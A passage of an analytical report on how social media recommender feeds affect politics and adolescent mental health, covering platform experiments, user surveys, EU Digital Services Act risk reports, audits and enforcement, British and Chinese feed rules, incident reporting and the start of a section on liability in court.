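Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.00010 and 0.00011. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real increase. The result is 7.84 × 0.00021 ÷ 0.00001², or about 16.5 million users in each group.

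| Increase in yearly cases per 100,000 | Length of test | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 11 | One year | 16.5 million |
| 10 to 11 | Four weeks | 214 million |
| 10 to 20 | One year | 235,000 |

A year-long test with a million users in each group would have only about a 10% chance of detecting the smaller increase. On a service with a billion users, that increase would mean 10,000 more cases a year. The company would also need to know who had fallen ill, which its logs of clicks and watch time do not record.

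An A/B test can also miss an effect that reaches both groups. While only 1% of users have a new ranking, publishers have little reason to change what they post. Once most users have it, publishers may write angrier posts, as a Polish party told Facebook it had done after the 2018 ranking change. Users kept on the old ranking will then see angrier posts too, so the two groups may look alike even though both are worse off.

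### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

The largest public experiments on feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, when Meta worked with outside academics. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which a random group of users got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months, while a control group kept the normal ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

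People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the two apps and moved some of that time to TikTok and YouTube. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet surveys found no significant change in users' knowledge of the election, whether they voted, or affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party and its supporters. The experiment was large enough to detect a change in polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations, so it would have detected a large effect on the average participant.

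*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a related experiment that reduced the content 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The reduction had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not censor the findings. Michael Wagner, an academic who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

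A more specific dispute concerns the control group. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues' published study did not report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a different set of Meta's data and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from 3 November, about six weeks into the experiment. Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranking that, for part of the experiment, showed less untrustworthy news than usual.

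The study found 41% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the entire 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the normal ranking would have shown only about 22% less (1 − 0.59 ÷ 0.76). This estimate is rough because Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy content differently, and the true correction is probably smaller because the changes covered only part of the period. Their criticism weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary ranking protected users from misinformation, but does not reverse it. It also means the finding on attitudes comes partly from a feed that Meta had made unusually safe.

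### Hostile posts on Twitter and X

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 US Twitter users. In February 2023, the study collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each user and the ten newest posts from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order.

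Posts from the engagement ranking were angrier and more hostile to the user's political opponents than posts from the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues found that they also made users feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Users slightly preferred the ranking's posts overall, but they liked its political posts less than the chronological ones. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the service, so it succeeded by that measure despite showing political posts that users valued less.

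The researchers also built a feed from the posts users said they wanted. It contained less anger, and its political posts were less partisan and less hostile. But they were less partisan mainly because the feed left out posts from the other side, and less hostile mainly because it left out attacks on the user's own side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same, so asking people what they want would not by itself produce a more civil feed.

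Those ratings recorded how people felt straight after reading a post. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effect lasted longer in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. An AI model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. It counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of them.

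After three days without changes, the extension altered some participants' feeds for a week. In the first experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the second, it added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants then rated their warmth towards the other party's supporters from 0 to 100. Compared with control groups, warmth rose by 2.1 points in the first experiment and fell by 2.5 in the second. The researchers equate each shift to about three years of the long-term change in American attitudes.

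Both results are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 points for the rise and 0.17 to 4.79 for the fall, so either effect could be tiny. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted, and most participants did not notice the change to their feeds. This suggests they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

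The extension did not measurably change how much time people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts, so an A/B test that tracked only engagement would have shown no effect.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Most feed experiments take algorithmic ranking away from people who are used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also switched some users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. X let users choose between the two feeds, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

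| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 points | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 (not significant) |

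Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on a combined index of political attitudes. Switching it off had an estimated effect of 0.02, which was precise enough to rule out a 0.12 shift back. Neither change altered affective polarization or which party people supported.

The researchers' explanation is that people keep following the accounts they discover. X's algorithm showed more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed. People new to the algorithm began following conservative activists, and would still see those activists' posts if they returned to a chronological feed. A shift towards conservative opinions is not in itself a harm, and a shift to the left would be just as relevant here. The experiment is evidence that a ranking can change what people think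 about current events within weeks, and that turning it off may not undo the change.

### Why the results differ

The lasting effect of followed accounts could explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes. Their participants had already used Facebook's or Instagram's algorithm and kept their friends and followed accounts when it was switched off. However, X users who had chosen the chronological feed may have been easier to influence. They were slightly older and more educated, and more of them used X for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the contrast, but the researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured.

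The studies also differed in how much content they changed. Uncivil posts made up about 3% of what Facebook's control group saw, so halving them affected one or two posts in every hundred. In the browser-extension study, hostile political posts made up 10.6% of the feed, and the extension moved nearly all of them out of sight. The two studies' definitions of these posts are not identical, and Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people with a fair amount of politics in their feeds. Quantity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because adding just 23% more hostile posts produced an effect.

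Some opinions are also easier to move than others. Many people have had firm feelings about the two parties for years, while their views on a criminal investigation or a foreign leader may still be forming. Gauthier and colleagues found that views on those newer issues shifted but feelings about the parties did not.

The studies of Twitter and X are therefore not entirely consistent. In the 2023 audit, the engagement ranking selected more hostile posts, and in the 2024 experiment such posts made people colder towards their opponents. This suggests the ranking should increase polarization, yet switching on X's whole algorithm for seven weeks did not measurably increase it. Perhaps the effect was too small to detect, or other changes in the feed offset it. X also kept changing its algorithm between the studies.

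All these experiments changed the feeds of only a tiny share of a platform's users. Participants still talked to friends who used the ordinary ranking, and politicians still wrote posts to suit it. Finding no effect from changing one person's feed for a few weeks therefore doesn't rule out an effect from changing everyone's for ten years. But the lack of evidence about that larger change is not a reason to assume it would have an effect.

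### Asking users about bad experiences

A platform can also ask people what happened to them. Instagram did so in June and July 2021 with its Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey. An internal presentation that later became public in a lawsuit lists the 22 questions (Instagram, 2024). One asked, "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" Others covered bullying, violent images, self-harm, and feeling worse about oneself because of other people's posts. Users could answer "yes, during the last 7 days", "yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "no".

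The Center for Countering Digital Hate puts the number of respondents at almost 240,000 in *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*. Each person was asked about five problems chosen at random from a list of 22, so each question had roughly 54,000 answers on average. Of the respondents, 51.6% said they had experienced at least one of their five problems in the past week. The share who had experienced any of the 22 would have been higher. The list included frozen screens and too many adverts, so the overall share is not a measure of serious harm.

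The results for particular problems are more useful. The table combines the presentation's results for users aged 13 to 15 with figures from *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026).

| Experience in the past week, ages 13 to 15 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Saw someone else being bullied | 28% | Haidt and Rausch |
| Saw violent, bloody or disturbing images | 13% | Haidt and Rausch |
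| Received unwanted sexual advances | 13% | Haidt and Rausch |
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 27% of girls, 15% of boys | Instagram |
| Were bullied | 9% of girls, 14% of boys | Instagram |

According to Claims Journal (2026), 19% of this age group also reported seeing unwanted nudity or sexual images. Meta replied that the figure came from a survey of users, not a review of posts. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in his testimony.

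Surveys of users' recent experiences can be inaccurate, because people misremember dates and those who have had a bad week may be keener to answer. Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook safety manager who returned to advise Instagram, first told Meta's leaders that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances in a week. Bejar acknowledges in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023) that the research team later revised this to 13%. So large a revision calls for caution, but even the lower figure is about one in eight users of that age in a week.

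A more serious weakness of counting rule-breaking posts as a measure of harm is that the count misses most bad experiences. Bejar told Meta's leaders that only 1% of people with a bad experience reported the content, and that only 2% of those got it removed. Of 10,000 users, about 5,100 would have a bad experience in a week, 51 would report it and one would see the content taken down. Some of this gap is reasonable, since a platform shouldn't remove every post that upsets somebody. During Bejar's earlier years at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems people reported did not break its rules. In half of the cases that teenagers rated as most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider.

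Meta prefers to cite prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Users can have frequent bad experiences even when prevalence is low. If one view in 2,000 is of a post that breaks the rules, a teenager who sees 2,000 posts a week has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one such post that week. Prevalence also leaves out harm from permitted posts, including most of those that make a girl dislike her body.

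A survey alone cannot show what caused an experience. Instagram partly solved this by asking some of the survey questions to a holdout group that had not received its recent well-being changes. The group was large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Users with the changes reported seeing fewer disturbing images but had more concerns about privacy. A company could test a new ranking the same way to learn about harms that engagement figures leave out.

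The survey also shows that not all bad experiences on an app are due to its recommender. Among people who had received unwanted sexual advances, 69% said it happened in private messages, and 94% of the advances came from strangers. A recommender might have connected them with some of those strangers, but changing the order of posts would not stop the messages.

### Social media and adolescent mental health

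Depression and anxiety among adolescents rose in many Western countries during the 2010s, as smartphones made social media constantly available. Haidt and Rausch argue that social media is not safe for adolescents today and that its spread was a major cause of the rise. They describe their essay as the case for the prosecution.

Haidt and Rausch present strong evidence of direct harm. Social media exposes millions of adolescents to bullying, sexual approaches and violent videos, and Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who disputes this. Many young people also believe that social media harms them. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 25% of teenage girls said it hurt their mental health and 50% said it hurt their sleep, though 74% of teenagers said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives. However, people are not always right about what causes their moods.

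The dispute is mainly about depression and anxiety. Adolescents who use social media heavily are more often depressed, but depression could also lead them to spend more time online, and a third factor, such as trouble at home, could cause both. Critics add that in many randomised trials, persuading heavy users to quit had only small effects on mental health in the short term. Haidt and Rausch count the same kind of trial as evidence that social media causes harm, which is compatible with the average effect being small.

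A small average effect can also matter in a large population. Suppose depression scores follow a bell curve and 10% of adolescents are above the cut-off for a diagnosis. If social media raises everyone's score by 0.05 standard deviations, the share above the cut-off rises to about 10.9%, which is about 9,000 more adolescents per million. That would be a serious harm, though too small on its own to explain a very large rise in depression.

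Trials of quitting social media are also hard to interpret. In Meta's 2020 trial, Project Mercury, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025). But people know when they have quit, and may report feeling better because they expect to. A week is also too short to tell a lasting improvement from a pleasant break. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, participants aged 18 to 24 could choose whether to take a week off, and those who expected to benefit were probably more likely to try it.

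Few trials have involved adolescents. *A Pilot Randomised Trial on Smartphone and Social Media Abstinence* tested 21 days without smartphones or social media among 82 British pupils aged 13 to 18. With two equal groups, a trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, far larger than anyone should expect. EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* reports that restrictions in a UK government trial improved teenagers' health but had some social drawbacks.

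A much larger trial in Bradford, England, was due to begin in autumn 2026. Born in Bradford's *The IRL trial* describes a plan to recruit 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, some of whom will use an app that limits their social media. The University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* calls it the first major trial of its kind among adolescents. If the researchers assigned pupils individually to two equal groups, they could detect an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations. Assigning whole classes or year groups would make the trial less precise but would show what happens when friends cut down on social media together.

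The effect of quitting social media alone could differ greatly from the effect of quitting together. Haidt and Rausch cite a study led by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn, in which US students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When asked about giving up the apps along with most other students on their campus, they would, on average, have paid for it to happen. Someone who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay, so a trial of individual quitting may underestimate the benefit of everyone using social media less.

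On present evidence, social media probably worsens some adolescents' mental health, and the average effect of quitting for a few weeks is probably small. It is much less certain whether social media was a major cause of the rise in adolescent mental health problems in the 2010s. Haidt and Rausch accept that surveys and experiments run today cannot answer that question on their own.

### Separating the recommender from the rest of the product

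A trial in which people quit an app measures the effect of the whole product, because quitting removes not only the recommender but also private messages, bullying, like counts, late-night notifications and contact with friends. Young adults' regrets are equally hard to interpret. In a survey by Haidt and Rausch with the Harris Poll, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 27 wished that TikTok had never existed, while 15% wished the same of YouTube. Both rely heavily on recommendations, so having a recommender cannot by itself explain the difference.

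The most direct evidence on recommenders comes from the feed experiments, and most of it concerns politics. In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on people's well-being. But the participants were adults on a largely text-based service, and the measure was satisfaction with life, not depression, so the result is weak evidence about how watching short videos affects a 14-year-old.

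Time spent also complicates the comparison. If a recommender keeps a teenager up late, the lost sleep is part of its effect, even if every video was harmless. But a teenager who leaves one app may open another, as some participants did when Facebook and Instagram became less engaging. Researchers who track only one app would then overestimate the drop in total time people spent with recommenders.

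A better experiment would divide adolescents into three groups: one would keep the normal app, one would use it with posts only from accounts they follow, and one would quit. If quitting improved depression scores by 0.10 standard deviations and the followed-accounts feed improved them by 0.04, the recommender would account for about 40% of the benefit of quitting. Detecting the 0.04 difference would take about 9,800 adolescents in each group, more than twice as many as the whole Bradford trial plans to recruit. A platform could easily run this test. Outside researchers could attempt it on apps that already offer a feed of followed accounts, as the X experiment did, but they would have to recruit and pay the participants themselves.

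## Reporting and auditing the risks of large platforms

Platforms could run many of the experiments that outside researchers cannot afford, but few laws require or encourage them to. The strongest is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their own services every year and publish the results.

### The yearly cycle

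1. The platform assesses its systemic risks (Article 34). These cover illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security, and harm to health or children. It must consider how its recommender system affects each of them. It also has to do this before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks.
2. It takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks (Article 35). These may include changing the recommender, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in a client briefing.
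3. An independent firm, which the platform chooses and pays, audits its compliance (Article 37). Unless the result is fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will respond.
4. The platform publishes the risk report, the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit (Article 42). It may remove confidential passages.
5. The European Commission can demand documents, open an investigation and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €1.2 billion.

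The public gets this information late. According to Google, the auditor EY finished its second audit of YouTube on 27 August 2025. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) came out that December and covers the year from July 2024, so a change made to YouTube's recommender that month could have gone unreported for 17 months.

Companies also choose their own methods. Google wrote 42 "risk statements" and rated the severity and likelihood of each harm to estimate the inherent risk, meaning the risk without any safeguards. It then estimated the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with its safeguards in place. Google acknowledges that the inherent risk is hypothetical, because its services always have safeguards. Nobody can observe YouTube without them, so outsiders cannot check how much of the claimed reduction in risk is real.

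The duty to assess new features in advance has produced the quickest result so far. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching and liking videos, because TikTok had launched it in France and Spain without first assessing the risks. The Commission did not have to prove that the rewards had harmed anyone. TikTok suspended them within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

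### What TikTok's report shows about its feed

In its 2025 risk report, TikTok uses the term "concentrated content" for what others call rabbit holes, meaning repeated videos on one theme that may harm people even if each video follows the rules. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examined how the report assesses this risk.

| What a reader might ask | What the report gives | What is missing |
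|---|---|---|
| How serious is the risk? | Severity "Medium-High", probability "Likely", residual risk "Medium" | A rating for the recommender, or separate ratings for minors and adults |
| How often do people see runs of similar videos? | An acknowledgement that it happens | Any frequency, or whether the videos become more extreme |
| How much repetition does TikTok allow? | A statement that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information" | The limit |
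| Do the safeguards work? | Removals of videos that broke rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges | The number of similar videos that people still see |
| Do the users' own controls work? | How many people use them | What changes in the feed afterwards |

The fourth row has the most serious problem. TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", software that spaces out similar videos that the rules allow, while removals involve videos that the rules forbid. TikTok could double its removals without changing how many permitted videos about sadness a teenager sees in a row, so the removal figures are not evidence for the "Medium" rating.

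TikTok could measure dispersion directly from its logs. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of a teenager's videos are about sadness. If the videos came in random order, the chance that any five in a row were all about sadness would be 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If the logs showed such runs 1 in 1,000 times, the feed would be bunching these videos rather than spacing them out. TikTok would also need to report the total, because a teenager who watches 300 videos a day would still see 30 about sadness, however well they were spaced.

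According to an internal review that Bloomberg obtained, TikTok had a control group of about 10% of its users, from whom it withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Martin reports that the group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Withholding a safety feature from children for a long time is hard to defend, particularly if the company already has reason to think it works. But a platform that has compared users with and without such a feature should at least include the result in its risk report.

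Other companies' reports have similar gaps. Knight Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* compared the EU reports of Meta and TikTok with internal documents from US lawsuits. Both companies had studied how recommenders and notifications prolong use, but their public reports dealt mainly with harmful content. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. A report that lists such a reminder as a safeguard without giving that figure misleads readers about how much protection it offers. The institute's *Measuring Risk II* (2026) found a similar contrast between internal documents and public reports at Snap and YouTube.

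Google's report includes one measure of what people watch, YouTube's violative view rate. It closely resembles Meta's prevalence figure and also leaves out harm from permitted videos.

### What the auditors test

An audit could fill some of these gaps. The EU's audit rules, published on EUR-Lex, define a test as "measurements, experiments or other checks", including checks of algorithmic systems. An auditor could therefore run audit accounts, or ask TikTok for the feeds of a random sample of teenagers, and count how often similar videos appear in a row.

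Checking the duties that are easiest to audit shows little about a feed's effects. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined how auditors of YouTube, Meta and TikTok checked compliance with three duties related to algorithms: limits on profiling minors, transparency about recommenders, and limits on using sensitive data to target adverts. To check transparency, an auditor can compare the platform's published explanation of its ranking with internal documents, so TikTok could pass with an accurate explanation even if its feed were harmful. The audit methods also suit systems that stay the same, but a recommender changes with each user's behaviour and each new model.

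Articles 34 and 35 cover the more important questions, but DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) points out that these duties have no settled benchmarks. An auditor can establish that TikTok has a dispersion model and followed its own procedure for assessing it. But nobody has defined how many sad videos in a row are too many, so the auditor has no standard for failing the result. Even simple checks can be inconclusive. X's auditor could not say whether the company had kept the documents behind its risk assessment, because it could not verify that they existed.

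The audit results look worse overall than they do for individual duties. In the 2025 cycle, 19 platforms received negative overall opinions, according to the magazine Compact (2026). Only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. But KPMG (2026), which audits platforms under the DSA, found that only 6% of the opinions on individual duties were negative, down from 11% a year earlier.

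A single failed duty makes a platform's overall audit opinion negative. If a platform has 40 audited duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it has about a 92% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.94⁴⁰). The overall opinion therefore does little to distinguish a platform that filed a form late from one whose feed is dangerous. A reader can learn more from the auditor's conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 and the evidence used to reach them. Sometimes these conclusions contain little, because the Commission's own investigations limit what auditors can conclude, according to KPMG.

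### Investigations, commitments and fines

The Commission has more power to investigate than an auditor has, and since early 2026 it has used that power to examine the design of feeds. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation. The company can inspect the evidence and reply, and the case may end with binding commitments, a decision that the company broke the law, or no action.

| Date | Company | Subject | Result |
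|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AliExpress | Several duties, including transparency about its recommender | Binding commitments, checked by a monitoring trustee |
| December 2025 | X | Paid verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data | Fine of €120 million |
| December 2025 | TikTok | Advertising records | Binding commitments |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design, including the recommender | Preliminary finding |
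| April 2026 | Meta | Children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design, including the recommender | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | TikTok | Protection of minors | Preliminary finding |
| November 2026 | TikTok | Repeated recommendation of similar videos | Preliminary finding |

The Commission is investigating X's recommender, and in January 2026 it widened the investigation to cover a planned switch to a system based on the company's chatbot, Grok. This investigation is separate from the fine reported in GRC Report's *Europe Begins Digital Services Act Enforcement with X Fine*. The fine did not concern X's ranking.

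The February case against TikTok concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the recommender together. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission accuses the company of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also says that TikTok's reminders to stop are easy to dismiss and that its parental controls require time and skill from parents. It wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. In July it asked Meta for similar changes, including a recommender that is "less engagement-oriented", according to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026).

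The November case is only about the recommender. Officials told journalists that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking. They analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, and deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos. Martin reports their conclusions about TikTok's safeguards: dispersion is ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

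TikTok's risk report left out these outcomes, so the investigation has already added information that the reports and audits did not. The Commission keeps its test methods secret to stop platforms from tuning their feeds to pass. This is reasonable while a case is open, but it prevents outsiders from judging how typical the test feeds were. TikTok usually objects to audit accounts on the grounds that their feeds are not typical.

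The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for and less on how long they watch. This would probably help a teenager who lingers on sad videos without wanting more of them, but it would do less for one with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos. The 2023 Twitter study found that explicit choices don't guarantee a healthy feed. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. The word "solely" makes this rule weak, because a company could add one survey question with a tiny weight and leave the feed almost unchanged.

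The legal basis is also open to challenge. The DSA neither bans nor defines addictive design, though its preamble mentions interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addiction. The Commission therefore has to argue that the companies did a poor job of assessing and reducing a foreseeable risk. Proving this is easier than proving that a feed made a particular person ill, and the approach suits a harm spread over many people. However, the companies can dispute what an adequate assessment would have been, since the Commission had set no standard in advance.

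Enforcement has also been slow. The Commission opened its main TikTok investigation on 19 February 2024 and took almost 33 months to issue its preliminary finding on repeated recommendations. According to *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), by the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, this was the fifth preliminary finding in the case, and none had yet had far-reaching consequences for the company. The German group argues that the Commission could already intervene, and the DSA does allow interim measures where there is an urgent risk of serious damage.

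If TikTok agrees to change its feed, somebody will have to check whether the change works. Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design* proposes combining the company's own measurements with independent monitoring of specific outcomes, and cites the AliExpress trustee as a possible model. Waymo's school bus violations continued after its software fix, which is a good argument for monitoring outcomes independently.

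### Feed rules in Britain and China

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is more specific about what platforms should change. Under codes from the regulator, Ofcom, which took effect in July 2025, services whose recommenders pose a significant risk to children should keep pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. They should also make other harmful material, such as violent videos, less prominent. A company may protect children in another way, but must show that its method meets the Act's requirements. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

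Ofcom can test such a rule by opening accounts registered to children and counting what appears. But the rule applies to categories of content, so a filter might remove every video that promotes anorexia and still leave hundreds of cheerful ones about small meals. The Commission's November case concerns this kind of feed.

Under another Ofcom code, on illegal content, some higher-risk services that A/B test changes to their recommenders should also measure whether a change would expose people to more illegal content. This adds to what they learn from tracking engagement, but it doesn't measure users' health. Britain has no compulsory yearly audit like the EU's, but Ofcom can order a report by an outside expert. It can also demand data; TikTok, X and Meta challenged this in court and lost in October 2026.

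China has regulated recommendation algorithms directly since 1 March 2022. Its rules forbid companies from using algorithms to make users addicted or induce them to spend excessively. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations and delete the labels the system uses to describe them. A company whose service can influence public opinion must register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. The public register briefly describes how each algorithm works but does not include weights or measurements of harm.

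The Chinese rules also require platforms to promote "mainstream values" and give the state considerable control over what people see, so complying with them does not show that a platform is safe. The fines are small, at up to 100,000 yuan (about €12,000), but the authorities can put pressure on companies in other ways. Both the Chinese rules and the DSA give users a right to switch off recommendations, but the X experiment suggested that doing so may not undo a feed's earlier effects.

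### Why a feed has no crash report

None of these laws requires a platform to report each time its recommender contributes to harm, the way NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes. The closest duties are China's requirement that platforms report illegal information they discover and the DSA's requirement that they alert the police if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life. Neither requires the platform to explain what its recommender did.

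Such a report could contain:

- what happened, and how the platform learned of it
- the user's age group and country
- how many items on the subject the user saw in the previous 30 days, and for how long
- how many of them came from recommendations, searches and followed accounts
- the version of the ranking, and any safety feature that was off or withheld
- what the platform has changed since.

The harder problem is deciding what triggers a report. Some feed failures are nearly as distinct as a crash. In February 2025 an error filled some people's Instagram Reels with violent videos, and Meta fixed it and apologised. That event had a start, an end and a technical cause, so Meta could have reported it much as a carmaker reports a defect.

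Most harm from a feed has no such boundaries, so a law could require a report when exposure reaches a set amount. The threshold might be 50 recommended self-harm videos in a day to an account registered to a minor. Platforms could detect this automatically, without waiting for someone to get hurt. But they would have to agree on what counts as a self-harm video, and a company could avoid reporting by capping recommendations at 49. On a service with a million teenage users, if 3% reached the threshold each month, the platform would file 30,000 reports. Monthly totals by age group would be more useful than individual reports of what children watched, and much less intrusive.

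Individual reports of deaths would be few enough to manage but easy to misread. Suppose a platform has 10 million teenage users, 3% of whom have feeds full of self-harm posts, and 500 of the 10 million die by suicide in a year. About 15 of the 500 would have had such a feed by coincidence, yet a reporter could describe each of the 15 as a case in which the algorithm killed a child. If 60 had such a feed, four times as many as coincidence predicts, that would deserve an urgent investigation. It would not prove that the feeds caused the deaths, since teenagers who are already ill may look for such posts. Each report should therefore come with the same records for several similar users who did not die, ideally including some with the same illness.

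In Britain, when a coroner investigates a child's death, Ofcom can require a platform to provide information about what the child saw and how it reached them, including the role of algorithms. This power would have helped in Molly Russell's case, where the published counts do not show how each post reached her. But the process starts with the coroner, so it covers only deaths that someone already suspects were connected to social media, and it produces no overall count.

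### Incident databases and the EU's AI Act

Voluntary databases cover some of what the law leaves out. The AI Incident Database collects news reports that people submit, and its editors group them into incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and classify incidents in the news. Both help identify what kinds of failure have occurred without needing companies' cooperation. News can also prompt official action, as it did in Waymo's school bus case.

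Neither database is suitable for comparing how often automated cars and recommendation feeds cause harm. The first entry in the AI Incident Database covers many disturbing videos on YouTube Kids and an unknown number of children, while another entry can cover a single collision. Coverage is also uneven. If journalists reported half of robotaxi injuries but only one in 10,000 harmful feeds, 100 injuries would produce 50 entries and 10,000 harmful feeds would produce one.

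Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must normally report within 15 days of learning of an incident, but the deadline is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

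The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The delay makes little difference to cars and social media feeds, because Article 73 covers hardly any of them. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's type-approval law. Future vehicle rules must take account of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, but these do not include the reporting duty. Feeds are not on the list of high-risk uses. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to add the recommender systems of the largest platforms, but the final law left them out. A few special cases could still qualify as high-risk, such as a system that targets job adverts.

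Adding feeds to the list would not be enough to produce useful reports. Under Article 73, a provider must report a harm once it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a crash, the damaged car suggests a link. A platform would seldom learn that a user had become ill, and unless it compared ill users' feeds with other people's, it would have no link to report.

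## Proving harm from recommender design in court

In March 2026, juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico found Meta liable over how its platforms affect young people, and the Los Angeles jury also found YouTube liable. The plaintiffs in the two cases used different legal theories, so the verdicts are evidence of different things.

### What a claimant has to prove

A person who blames an app for an illness usually sues for negligence or for a defective product. To win, the claimant has to persuade the jury that three things are more likely than not:

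1. The app's design was defective, or the company was careless in choosing it.
2. The design caused harm. It need not be the only cause, but it must be a substantial one.
3. The harm amounts to damage that money can compensate, such as an illness.

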